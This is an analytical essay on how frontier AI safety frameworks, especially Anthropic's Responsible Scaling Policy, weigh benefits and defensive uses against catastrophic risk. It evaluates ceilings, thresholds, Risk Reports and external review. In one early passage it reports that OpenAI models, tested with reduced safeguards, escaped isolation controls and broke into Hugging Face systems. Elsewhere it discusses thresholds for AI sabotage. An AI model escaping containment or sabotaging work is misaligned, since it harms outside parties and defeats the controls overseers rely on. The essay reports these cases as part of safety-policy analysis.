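# How frontier AI safety frameworks weigh benefits and defensive uses

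## How a safety framework reaches a decision, and where benefits can enter

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's policy on which abilities of highly capable AI models it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and what protections must be in place before it develops or releases a model that has them. The current frameworks of four leading developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, 8 April 2026).

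METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set them for halting development.

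Benefits complicate these policies because the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. Skill in biology that speeds up drug discovery may also make a biological weapon easier to build. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them or defenders fix them. Defensive use means using such a capability to protect against the same kind of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, discussed the trade-off in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) but did not resolve it. The Forum considered how much risk to accept for how much benefit a matter for public debate as well as for developers, but companies have to decide in the meantime.

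### From threat model to decision

Applying a safety framework starts with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to cause a disaster and by what steps. Analysts may work back from an outcome, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, to the help an attacker would need, or forward from what the model can do to the harm that could result. The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks most useful for severe, large-scale risks that go beyond what existing tools allow, have a credible path to harm, and could unfold quickly or be irreversible. Its members' frameworks all cover at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

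A company uses its threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which new duties begin. Google DeepMind defines its main thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A model that crosses a threshold can still be safe to release, but the company must determine whether it is and usually must add protections.

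Evaluations show how close a model is to a threshold. Testers give the model tools, extra computing time and other aids, because an attacker would do the same. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn if a model might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. Testing itself carries risk. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes how its models, running with reduced safeguards for a cybersecurity evaluation, got past their isolation controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous capabilities, whether or not it plans to release the model.

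Some safeguards limit what users can get out of a model: training it to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, and access restrictions. Others protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Companies estimate it by attacking their own safeguards and reasoning through the threat model again. For models at its critical thresholds, Google DeepMind also draws on a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind other safety-critical industries use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates of residual risk tend to be qualitative, and that any numbers often come from expert opinion because developers have no long record of accidents to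 count.

A company also has to choose a baseline for measuring marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, keeps the standard the same from year to year, but it may hold back a careful company while less careful competitors go ahead. A baseline that moves with the market avoids this problem but can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". For example, if each new model may add up to 2 units of risk to what is already on the market, ten models in a row that each add 1 unit would all pass, even though together they raise the total by 10.

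At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision. The options range from general release, to access restricted to vetted users such as security teams, to more safeguards or a halt. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and the same must be true of any company that makes these assessments without numbers.

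### Where benefits can enter

The final decision is the obvious place to weigh benefits, but a company can also give them weight at the earlier steps, sometimes without saying so.

Benefits can enter when a company chooses which risks its framework covers. A risk that is left out never triggers an evaluation, so the capability's usefulness takes precedence by default. Google DeepMind has thresholds for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation, while Anthropic's table of thresholds has neither. A company can have good reasons for leaving out a risk, for instance that the harm falls short of catastrophe or that another policy deals with it, but unless the reason is given, a reader cannot tell whether usefulness played a part. OpenAI at least lists biological and chemical capabilities as a source of severe risk in the same passage that mentions the discoveries they could unlock.

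The height of a threshold matters in a similar way. Under Google DeepMind's framework a model that reaches no threshold counts as acceptable for development and release, with no further weighing. A company that prizes help for defenders might therefore set its line well above ordinary bug-finding. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity gives an idea of how high a line can be. As the company explains in *Path to Astra*, a model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it along the way. (OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, which already calls for safeguards before release.)

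Safeguards make a model less useful. A classifier that blocks every question about dangerous viruses also blocks vaccine researchers, so a company may loosen it. It may instead keep the classifier for the public and exempt people it has vetted, as Anthropic does for trusted users in its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Benefits then affect who gets the capability. Restricting access to a small, vetted group can keep the risk low and still deliver much of the benefit, which makes it attractive even to a company that would never accept a high residual risk in exchange for benefits.

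The companies describe the acceptance of residual risk quite differently. Anthropic commits to explaining whether, and why, benefits justify the risks it has identified. Google DeepMind lets a model proceed without the recommended security level if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. OpenAI, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That phrase doesn't mention benefits, but someone must still judge what is sufficient, and they may be more lenient if the model is very useful.

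Benefits also enter, less visibly, when a company compares its model with competitors' models. If others already offer a similar model with weak protections, a company that withholds its own gives up the benefits and may prevent little harm. Google DeepMind's grounds for accepting a residual risk include the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk (the risk its own actions add) to justify going ahead, it must also publish an analysis of the benefits of continuing.

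A company that finds its own rules too burdensome can also rewrite them. Google DeepMind expects to change its framework as its understanding of risks and benefits improves, and Meta leaves itself free to do the same. Such changes are frequent. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions since May 2024, and Anthropic issued five between February and July 2026. The first of those five dropped Anthropic's commitment to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model came near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Revisions at such a moment deserve a close look because the company knows which product a looser rule would free from restrictions. Revisions can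 also make the rules stricter, as with the new monitoring Constantin describes, which adds about 20% in computing overhead.

### The three tests

A company might announce that it weighs benefits but set no limit on how much risk those benefits can justify, and publish nothing about the result. Its weighing would be explicit but neither bounded nor checkable, so each test needs a separate answer.

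| Test | Pass | Partial pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The company names the benefits that count, the decision they affect and how it compares them with risk, or it rules them out | The company mentions benefits as a general aim but ties them to no decision | The company does not mention benefits, or they could act only through undefined words such as "acceptable" |
| Bounded | The company sets a level of residual risk above which it will not release, whatever the benefit | A ceiling exists but covers only some risks, or has an exception, for example when a competitor releases first | A large enough benefit can justify any risk |
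| Checkable | The company publishes its evidence and reasoning, and independent reviewers who have seen the full material publish their view of the substance | The company publishes its reasoning, but outsiders cannot test it or review only whether the company followed its procedure | The company publishes only its conclusion |

A framework can score differently on the explicit test at each point where benefits can enter its decision. Google DeepMind's remark about "balancing safety with innovation" is too general to pass. Its provision on open weights comes closer, since it names a benefit and a decision, but it gives no method for weighing the benefit in that decision. A framework that excludes benefits from the release decision passes, because the reader then knows that they have zero weight.

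The bounded test is easy to misapply. A capability threshold tells a company when it should act. It isn't a ceiling on risk, because a model well past the threshold can still be released if its safeguards are good enough. A requirement that risk be "acceptable" isn't a ceiling either if the company considers benefits when deciding what is acceptable, since the limit then rises with the benefits. A ceiling can be qualitative, such as "no significant increase in the chance that a small group causes mass casualties", provided the company applies it regardless of the model's benefits. A framework that caps only marginal risk passes the test only in part, because repeated small increases can raise total risk without limit.

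Anthropic offers a useful test of whether outsiders can check a company's decision. It calls a risk report "significantly redacted" when someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. A report's length doesn't determine whether it passes. The test has to cover benefits as well as risks, or a company could document the dangers at length and assert the benefits in a sentence. A review of procedure only partly meets the test, since a company can follow every step and still reach a bad judgement. Promises of publication and review are evidence about the framework's text, and a company passes in practice only when it keeps them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, applies a similar standard and faults the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

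### Three decision rules

Some arithmetic makes the role of a ceiling clearer. Let R be the residual risk of a release and B its benefit, both in units of expected loss, so that B is the loss the release averts or the equivalent value it creates. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability: a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 units counts as 10. Let C be the risk ceiling. Three rules are then possible:

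- Ceiling alone: release if R ≤ C.
- Balancing alone: release if B > R.
- Both together: release if R ≤ C and B > R.

The figures below are illustrative. A company has a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and its ceiling is C = 10. It can release the model to everyone or only to vetted security teams.

| Release | R | B | Net benefit (B − R) | Ceiling alone | Balancing alone | Both together |
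|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 14 | 20 | 6 | No | Yes | No |
| Restricted | 4 | 12 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three rules allow restricted access. They differ on general release because its benefits outweigh its harms, but its risk is above the ceiling.

The ceiling alone would also allow a release with R = 9 and B = 2, which does more harm than good. Balancing without a ceiling puts no limit on R. If B for the general release rose to 30 while R stayed at 14, a company that picks the larger net benefit would prefer general release to restricted access, 16 against 8. That would be tolerable if B were reliable, but the company that estimates B also stands to earn the revenue, while much of the loss would fall on people who had no say.

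One objection to the ceiling is that it forbids a release that would leave the world better off by 6 units if the estimates are right. That is a real loss, and some of the benefits the public forgoes may themselves be protective. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how much one trusts the estimates. The case for a ceiling is strong where the estimates rest on expert opinion and the harm may be irreversible. Applying both rules together also screens out low-risk releases that are not worth having.

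Whether a company records defensive use as a benefit or as a reduction in risk can change its decision. Suppose that 5 of the 20 units of benefit from general release come from defenders who use the model to find and patch flaws before attackers with the same model can exploit them. The patches prevent harm that is included in the risk figure of 14, so the company may record them as lower risk instead. R then falls from 14 to 9, and B falls from 20 to 15 because the patches no longer count as a benefit. The net benefit is still 6 (15 − 9), so balancing alone gives the same answer. The other two rules now allow the general release, because an R of 9 is under the ceiling. A company that cut R to 9 but left B at 20 would count the same patches twice and report a net benefit of 11.

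The two ways of accounting describe the same facts, but only one permits the release. A company close to its risk ceiling therefore has a motive to count defensive benefits as a reduction in risk, and sometimes it will be right to. If the patches stop attacks that the release itself would make possible, they lower its residual risk. The Frontier Model Forum supports that treatment by listing society's resilience among the factors in judging whether a release is acceptable. If the patches close holes that criminals were already exploiting with older tools, the public still gains, but the release is as dangerous as before, so the gain belongs in B.

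A patch lowers R only if people install it before an attacker exploits the flaw. OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage, and lists underfunded maintenance among the long-standing problems that hinder them. Restricted access is one way to use this window. Vetted teams work with the model first, at R = 4, and the fixes people install in the meantime lower R for a later general release. A company that claims the lower figure should be able to show that patches were installed, since a count of flaws found is much weaker evidence, and that it has subtracted the same 5 units from B.

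## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from fixed safety levels to a risk-benefit determination

Anthropic has revised its framework more often than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and over nine versions it has turned benefits from a minor consideration into a central one. Under versions 1.0 to 2.2, in force from September 2023 to February 2026, the company promised to hold a model back unless safeguards kept its risks acceptable. Since version 3.0, it has promised to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

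### The duty to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic built the early versions of the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of protections that grow stricter as models become more capable. ASL-2 was for models well short of any capability threshold, while ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and theft of the model weights. In the original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic accepted that the levels "implicitly" required it to pause training whenever its scaling outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

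In the 2.x versions, this became a working rule. Anthropic could deploy or store a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 safeguards sufficed, or if it had passed a threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Neither condition mentions benefits, so on paper a model that might help cure a disease faced the same test as one that wrote advertising copy. The rule is close to a risk ceiling, since no benefit could exempt a model from it. It does less well on the explicit test, because benefits could still have influenced what Anthropic considered "acceptable" without readers being able to tell.

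In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, quote Anthropic's example: a "clearly bad actor" is scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops the actor, and AI would help to do so. At first, then, a benefit could override the safety levels only if it was protection against a disaster that another developer was about to cause.

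Version 2 broadened the exception. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it lowered them, it committed to pressing the US government for regulation. As Williams and Freund describe the new clause, a competitor's conduct was enough for Anthropic to use it, even without an emergency or a defensive purpose. The 2.x versions therefore only partly pass the bounded test.

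Anthropic also planned to consider benefits when deciding who could use its models with looser safeguards. Its non-binding plans for ASL-3 protections, published alongside version 2.0 in October 2024, included a vetting process for partners whose work required such access. Anthropic would judge partners on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their use was. It did not say whether a very valuable use could make up for weaker evidence of trustworthiness. Version 3.4 keeps exemptions for trusted users but gives no criteria for choosing those users.

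By early 2026 the fixed levels were becoming hard to apply. One threshold, AI R&D-4, described a model that could do a junior remote researcher's whole job at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to publish a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to Williams and Freund, one of its reasons was that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

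### The risk-benefit determination

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Four revisions followed, including version 3.3 on 26 May and the latest, version 3.4, on 8 July. In the introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that the policy is meant to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs from the point of view of the world at large. The old release conditions did not mention this purpose.

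Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those addressed in earlier reports. For each threat model, the company estimates the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and then it assesses the overall risk. For the next step, the "risk-benefit determination" (section 3.3 of the policy), Anthropic has committed to explain whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" and, if so, why.

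The provision is one sentence long. Anthropic does not list the benefits that count, and the policy never mentions defensive use as a benefit. Anthropic also doesn't say how to compare a probable gain in medicine with a small chance of catastrophe, whether a benefit to its customers counts as much as a benefit to everyone else, or what happens if the benefits don't justify the risks. The policy leaves that last decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer rather than requiring a halt. Version 3 is still more explicit than earlier versions because it mentions benefits and ties them to decisions on training and deployment. It falls short of a full pass because it commits Anthropic to weighing benefits against risks but gives almost no detail about how.

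Timing is a further weakness, because a Risk Report does not accompany each new model. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require the analysis to cover benefits. The public could therefore wait months after a release to learn why the company thought the benefits justified the risks. Anthropic can also assess similar models together if it justifies the grouping. This saves repetition, but a single determination might then cover both a model on general release and a similar one restricted to vetted users, although their risks and benefits differ.

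Anthropic must provide the fuller benefits analysis only when it judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk. It must then also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and report what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

The benefits analysis covers the benefits of keeping existing models or advancing the frontier. Anthropic's only examples are its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy, which are benefits of its position in the industry. The analysis could also include benefits to hospitals or security teams that rely on the model, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to discuss them. The policy also has no rule against double counting, so Anthropic could argue that its safety research lowers the risk to the world and then list the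 same research as a benefit. Software patches could be counted twice in the same way.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily approve the Risk Report themselves, then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. But if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

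The policy requires a benefits analysis when Anthropic relies "partly" on marginal risk, but it requires the extra approvals only when marginal risk plays a major role. If Anthropic relied on marginal risk to a modest degree, it would have to publish an analysis of benefits but would not need its Board's approval. More importantly, the size of the claimed benefits never triggers Board approval. If Anthropic found a high residual risk in one of its own models and justified it entirely by the model's value to medicine, with no appeal to what competitors were doing, two executives could approve that decision. It is hard to see why an appeal to competitors should need more oversight than an appeal to benefits, when both are reasons for accepting a risk that would otherwise be too high.

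### Whether anything acts as a ceiling

The determination on its own weighs risks against benefits without setting a ceiling on risk. Anthropic could still have set a ceiling elsewhere in the policy, most likely in its table of capability thresholds. For each threshold, the table lists the company's own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plans | Recommendation for the industry |
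|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections at least as strong as now | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| A substitute for the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | The same argument, holding even against well-resourced groups |
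| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Describe capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automation of research and development | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse critical AI development, test alignment and safeguards, publish reports with external review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders (the chief executive included) and the models themselves |

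The recommendations in the right-hand column would set qualitative limits on risk. A developer would fail the standard if it could not argue convincingly that its model leaves the chance of catastrophe roughly unchanged, however useful the model is. But Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It expects to meet those for the first and third thresholds but does not guarantee this.

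Anthropic's own plans are firmer, but its promise to maintain ASL-3 protections sets a minimum standard of safeguards rather than a limit on risk. The company could keep that promise while a much more dangerous model raised the residual risk. At the second and fourth thresholds, the gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations includes security. It recommends protection roughly at Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that Williams and Freund describe as protecting model weights against theft by states. Anthropic had previously treated that level as its own commitment.

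The policy comes closest to setting a fixed limit on risk in Appendix A, which sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. In the first, "Anthropic in the lead", the company has developed or will soon develop a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. There is no exception for benefits, so this would apply even to a highly capable model that could find and fix flaws across the world's software.

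The duty to delay lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it is significantly ahead, even if the model is just as dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November 2026 essay that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If so, the commitment could hold a model back for a few months at most, and Anthropic might never have the "clear evidence" needed to trigger it.

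In the second situation, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and again delay until it can. In the third, a single competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay.

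This leaves out the most important situation, in which Anthropic is level with a competitor whose protections are weak. Neither duty to delay applies there, so the company would rely on its judgement of benefits and marginal risk, even though commercial pressure to go ahead is greatest in that situation. Version 3 therefore fails the bounded test as a general rule, although Appendix A sets a temporary ceiling for one kind of model in favourable circumstances.

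Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added a statement that the appendix doesn't prevent cautionary steps in other cases, and that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The statement leaves Anthropic free to pause or take other precautions, but doesn't set a level of risk at which it must.

### No row for cyberattacks

Defenders make some of their strongest claims for AI in cybersecurity, yet neither version 3.1 nor version 3.4 of the policy has a row for cyberattacks in its table of thresholds. Revisions between the two versions changed the definitions for novel weapons and automated research, and renamed the row on sabotage.

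The earlier versions also had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of version 2.0, notes that the company listed "Cyber Operations" only as a capability needing significant investigation. Version 3.0 removed that listing. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyber risks are unlikely to result in catastrophe. That reason would fit the policy, which reserves the word for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to documents such as the Usage Policy. A cyberattack could therefore do enormous damage without meeting the policy's definition of catastrophe.

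Anthropic's framework has no threshold at which its staff must weigh the risks of a cyber capability against its defensive benefits, a less comfortable position than it was in February. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), cites cyberattacks alongside biological weapons when explaining how much the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards. He also says that well-directed AI systems are likely to be "among our best tools" for defence against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

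Anthropic could still do such a weighing despite the omission. It must cover at least the threat models in its table, and it can add others. If it adds cyberattacks to a Risk Report, the risk-benefit determination would presumably extend to them. The recommendation for automated research also covers catastrophic harm of any kind by any user, which would include a catastrophic cyberattack. But adding cyberattacks is voluntary, and Anthropic has not committed to follow the recommendation.

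### Who can check the determination

Anthropic commits to disclosing every redaction in a public Risk Report and to giving a brief reason where it can. It shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public text leaves out too much. Until version 3.4 of the policy, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the unredacted report. They now get one with minimal redactions.

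Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable, while the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board and the Trust can each determine that the report is significantly redacted. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also demand a review of any report, public or private, and must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and must have a reason to be candid, so a firm that depends on Anthropic's business would not qualify.

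The reviewers have eight topics to address. Four concern the report's substance: whether it contains enough information to assess the risks, how rigorous its reasoning is, where the reviewers disagree with its key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. The other four concern redactions: their scope, the reasons for them, whether they fairly balance the company's interests against the public's interest in transparency, and whether they affect any of the reviewers' disagreements.

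The eight topics do not include benefits, and the "balancing test" among them weighs secrecy against transparency, not a model's benefits against its risks. A reviewer can choose to challenge the benefits as one of the report's key claims, since nothing in the policy prevents it. But Anthropic selects reviewers for their experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities. An expert at detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities may have little to contribute on how many software flaws defenders will patch, or how much faster a drug will reach patients.

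The review also comes late, normally after the two executives have given their approval. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the Board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the Board and the Trust consider the report. Reviewers have no power to stop a release, though they can embarrass the company.

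Roughly once a year, Anthropic must also commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic excludes "substantive outcomes" from this review, so the reviewer might confirm that a report contains a risk-benefit determination and that the right people approved it, but would not assess whether the benefits justified the risks.

Version 3.4 defines "highly capable" more narrowly than version 3.1 did. In version 3.1, a dramatic acceleration meant progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 requires progress to be twice that rate and also twice the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Suppose the expected rate without AI is 1 unit a year, the fastest sustained rate was 1.5, and AI has raised progress to 2.2. That pace would meet version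 3.1's threshold of 2 but not version 3.4's threshold of 3. Version 3.4 also requires that the acceleration seem "likely" to lead to further acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it could.

Anthropic made the change to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It argues that if overall progress is steady or slowing, AI may be doing much of the work without progress being about to accelerate sharply. That is a fair point about the hazard the threshold is meant to address. But the same definition also determines when outsiders must review a heavily redacted report and when the lead commitment applies, so both now begin later.

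In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers with access to a private version agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just under the required doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold at that time. Anthropic deserves credit for the review, which the main rule did not require because the company had not classed any model as highly capable.

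On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Both statements can be true, but they make the policy hard to apply. The policy defines "highly capable" by reference to a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic says it has crossed the threshold without naming such a model. Read literally, the policy does not make review compulsory until there is one. In its plans for the threshold, Anthropic promises reports with external review and sets no condition about redactions, but a footnote describes the column containing those plans as a summary of commitments made elsewhere. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. The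 forecasts behind its decision are largely secret, so outsiders cannot test them.

### The collective-action argument and its critics

Anthropic justifies abandoning the old ceiling on the grounds that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company pauses development to improve its safeguards while others continue with weak ones, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, which could leave the world less safe. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

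The argument compares the risk that Anthropic's own models add with the amount by which risk from other developers would rise if Anthropic fell behind and lost its influence on them. If, for illustration, the first is 4 units and the second is 6, a pause would leave the world 2 units worse off, and a rule that forced one would do harm. But a company at the frontier also pushes its rivals to go faster. If that pressure adds 3 units of risk, a pause would remove those 3 as well as Anthropic's own 4, and the world would be 1 unit better off. The dispute is largely about how much risk from other developers would rise and how much risk the pressure on rivals adds, and nobody has measured either.

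Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" but thinks the influence it brings is worth it. He argues that responsible practices help a company recruit, and that rivals copy them once they start losing candidates over them. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but considers Anthropic's best practices still "woefully inadequate", so he thinks drawing other companies towards them does little to make up for drawing those companies into a faster race. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example would have less force. That concession weakens the case against pausing, since a company that dropped back a little would keep some of its influence.

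Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real but criticise the change. The old promise made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, perhaps strong enough to bring about the collective action that the company says is missing. They do not think people would react the same way if Anthropic concluded in a Risk Report that the risk was unacceptably high but justified deployment anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments and cite Anthropic's example without copying its new transparency. Under the new arrangements, the company largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

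Their overall view nevertheless became more favourable as they studied the policy. They compare three courses open to Anthropic. It could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, as it did. They prefer the third because it is honest about what the company would do, and they doubted that it would ever have paused. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

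The argument from honesty is a good one against making a promise that the company expected to break, but a weaker one for having no general ceiling. Anthropic could have set a limit high enough that ordinary competition would not bring it near, and kept it whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund suggest less burdensome measures that would also have bound the company: a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or Board approval for every model above a certain capability. Anthropic could have adopted either and stayed at the frontier. Requiring Board approval would also have closed part of the gap in the approval rules, since it would have covered decisions that rested on large benefits.

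They also argued that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has moved in that direction. Amodei now proposes federal legislation that would mandate risk assessments, testing and auditing, place evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies, and limit the pace of development. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators, which may in time address part of the criticism that it evaluates itself.

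Anthropic has also slowed down without a rule requiring it to. On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors punish every delay. The delay counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never pause once it had dropped the promise. But it does not restore the ceiling, because Anthropic chose its length and will decide for itself when the model is safe enough to train.

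Like the policy, the same essay separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants all developers to do. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

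## Anthropic's Risk Reports and restricted releases: the determination in practice

Anthropic has published two Risk Reports since it rewrote its policy, one in February 2026 and one on 14 August. Both times it concluded that the benefits of its work justify the risks. Its argument relied almost entirely on the risks being low, and it did little to measure the benefits. Defensive use mattered much more in April, when the company gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected security teams and withheld it from the public. The policy did not govern that decision.

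### February: two sentences on page 91

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February deals mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. About 74 of its 104 pages cover the policy's four threat models, including 45 on sabotage by AI systems. About four pages cover the benefits, and the determination is two sentences long.

In the first sentence Anthropic states that the risks are low for every threat model, with the caveat that it finds its own effect on the speed of the whole industry hard to analyse. In the second it states that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do a number of potentially beneficial things. (The second sentence begins a clause with "while" and never finishes it, so the passage can't have had much editing.)

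Anthropic is therefore weighing the benefits of being a frontier company, not those of releasing Opus 4.6. It names three: putting extra effort into especially valuable uses, such as healthcare and the life sciences; making safety practices cheap enough for other developers to copy; and informing policymakers and the public about AI. It does not list cyber defence. The closest mention is a line in an appendix, where Anthropic gives research into how attackers use AI models as an example of its work on other risks.

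Anthropic counts only the benefits it adds beyond what the rest of the industry provides. This is sensible, because a biologist who could get the same help from a rival's model would lose little if Claude disappeared. Anthropic cites discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and more than 10,000 scientists who used its research connectors over 28 days, but it doesn't estimate how much further anyone got than they would have with another model. Its evidence on safety practices is somewhat better. For example, other developers now use alignment methods that Anthropic developed.

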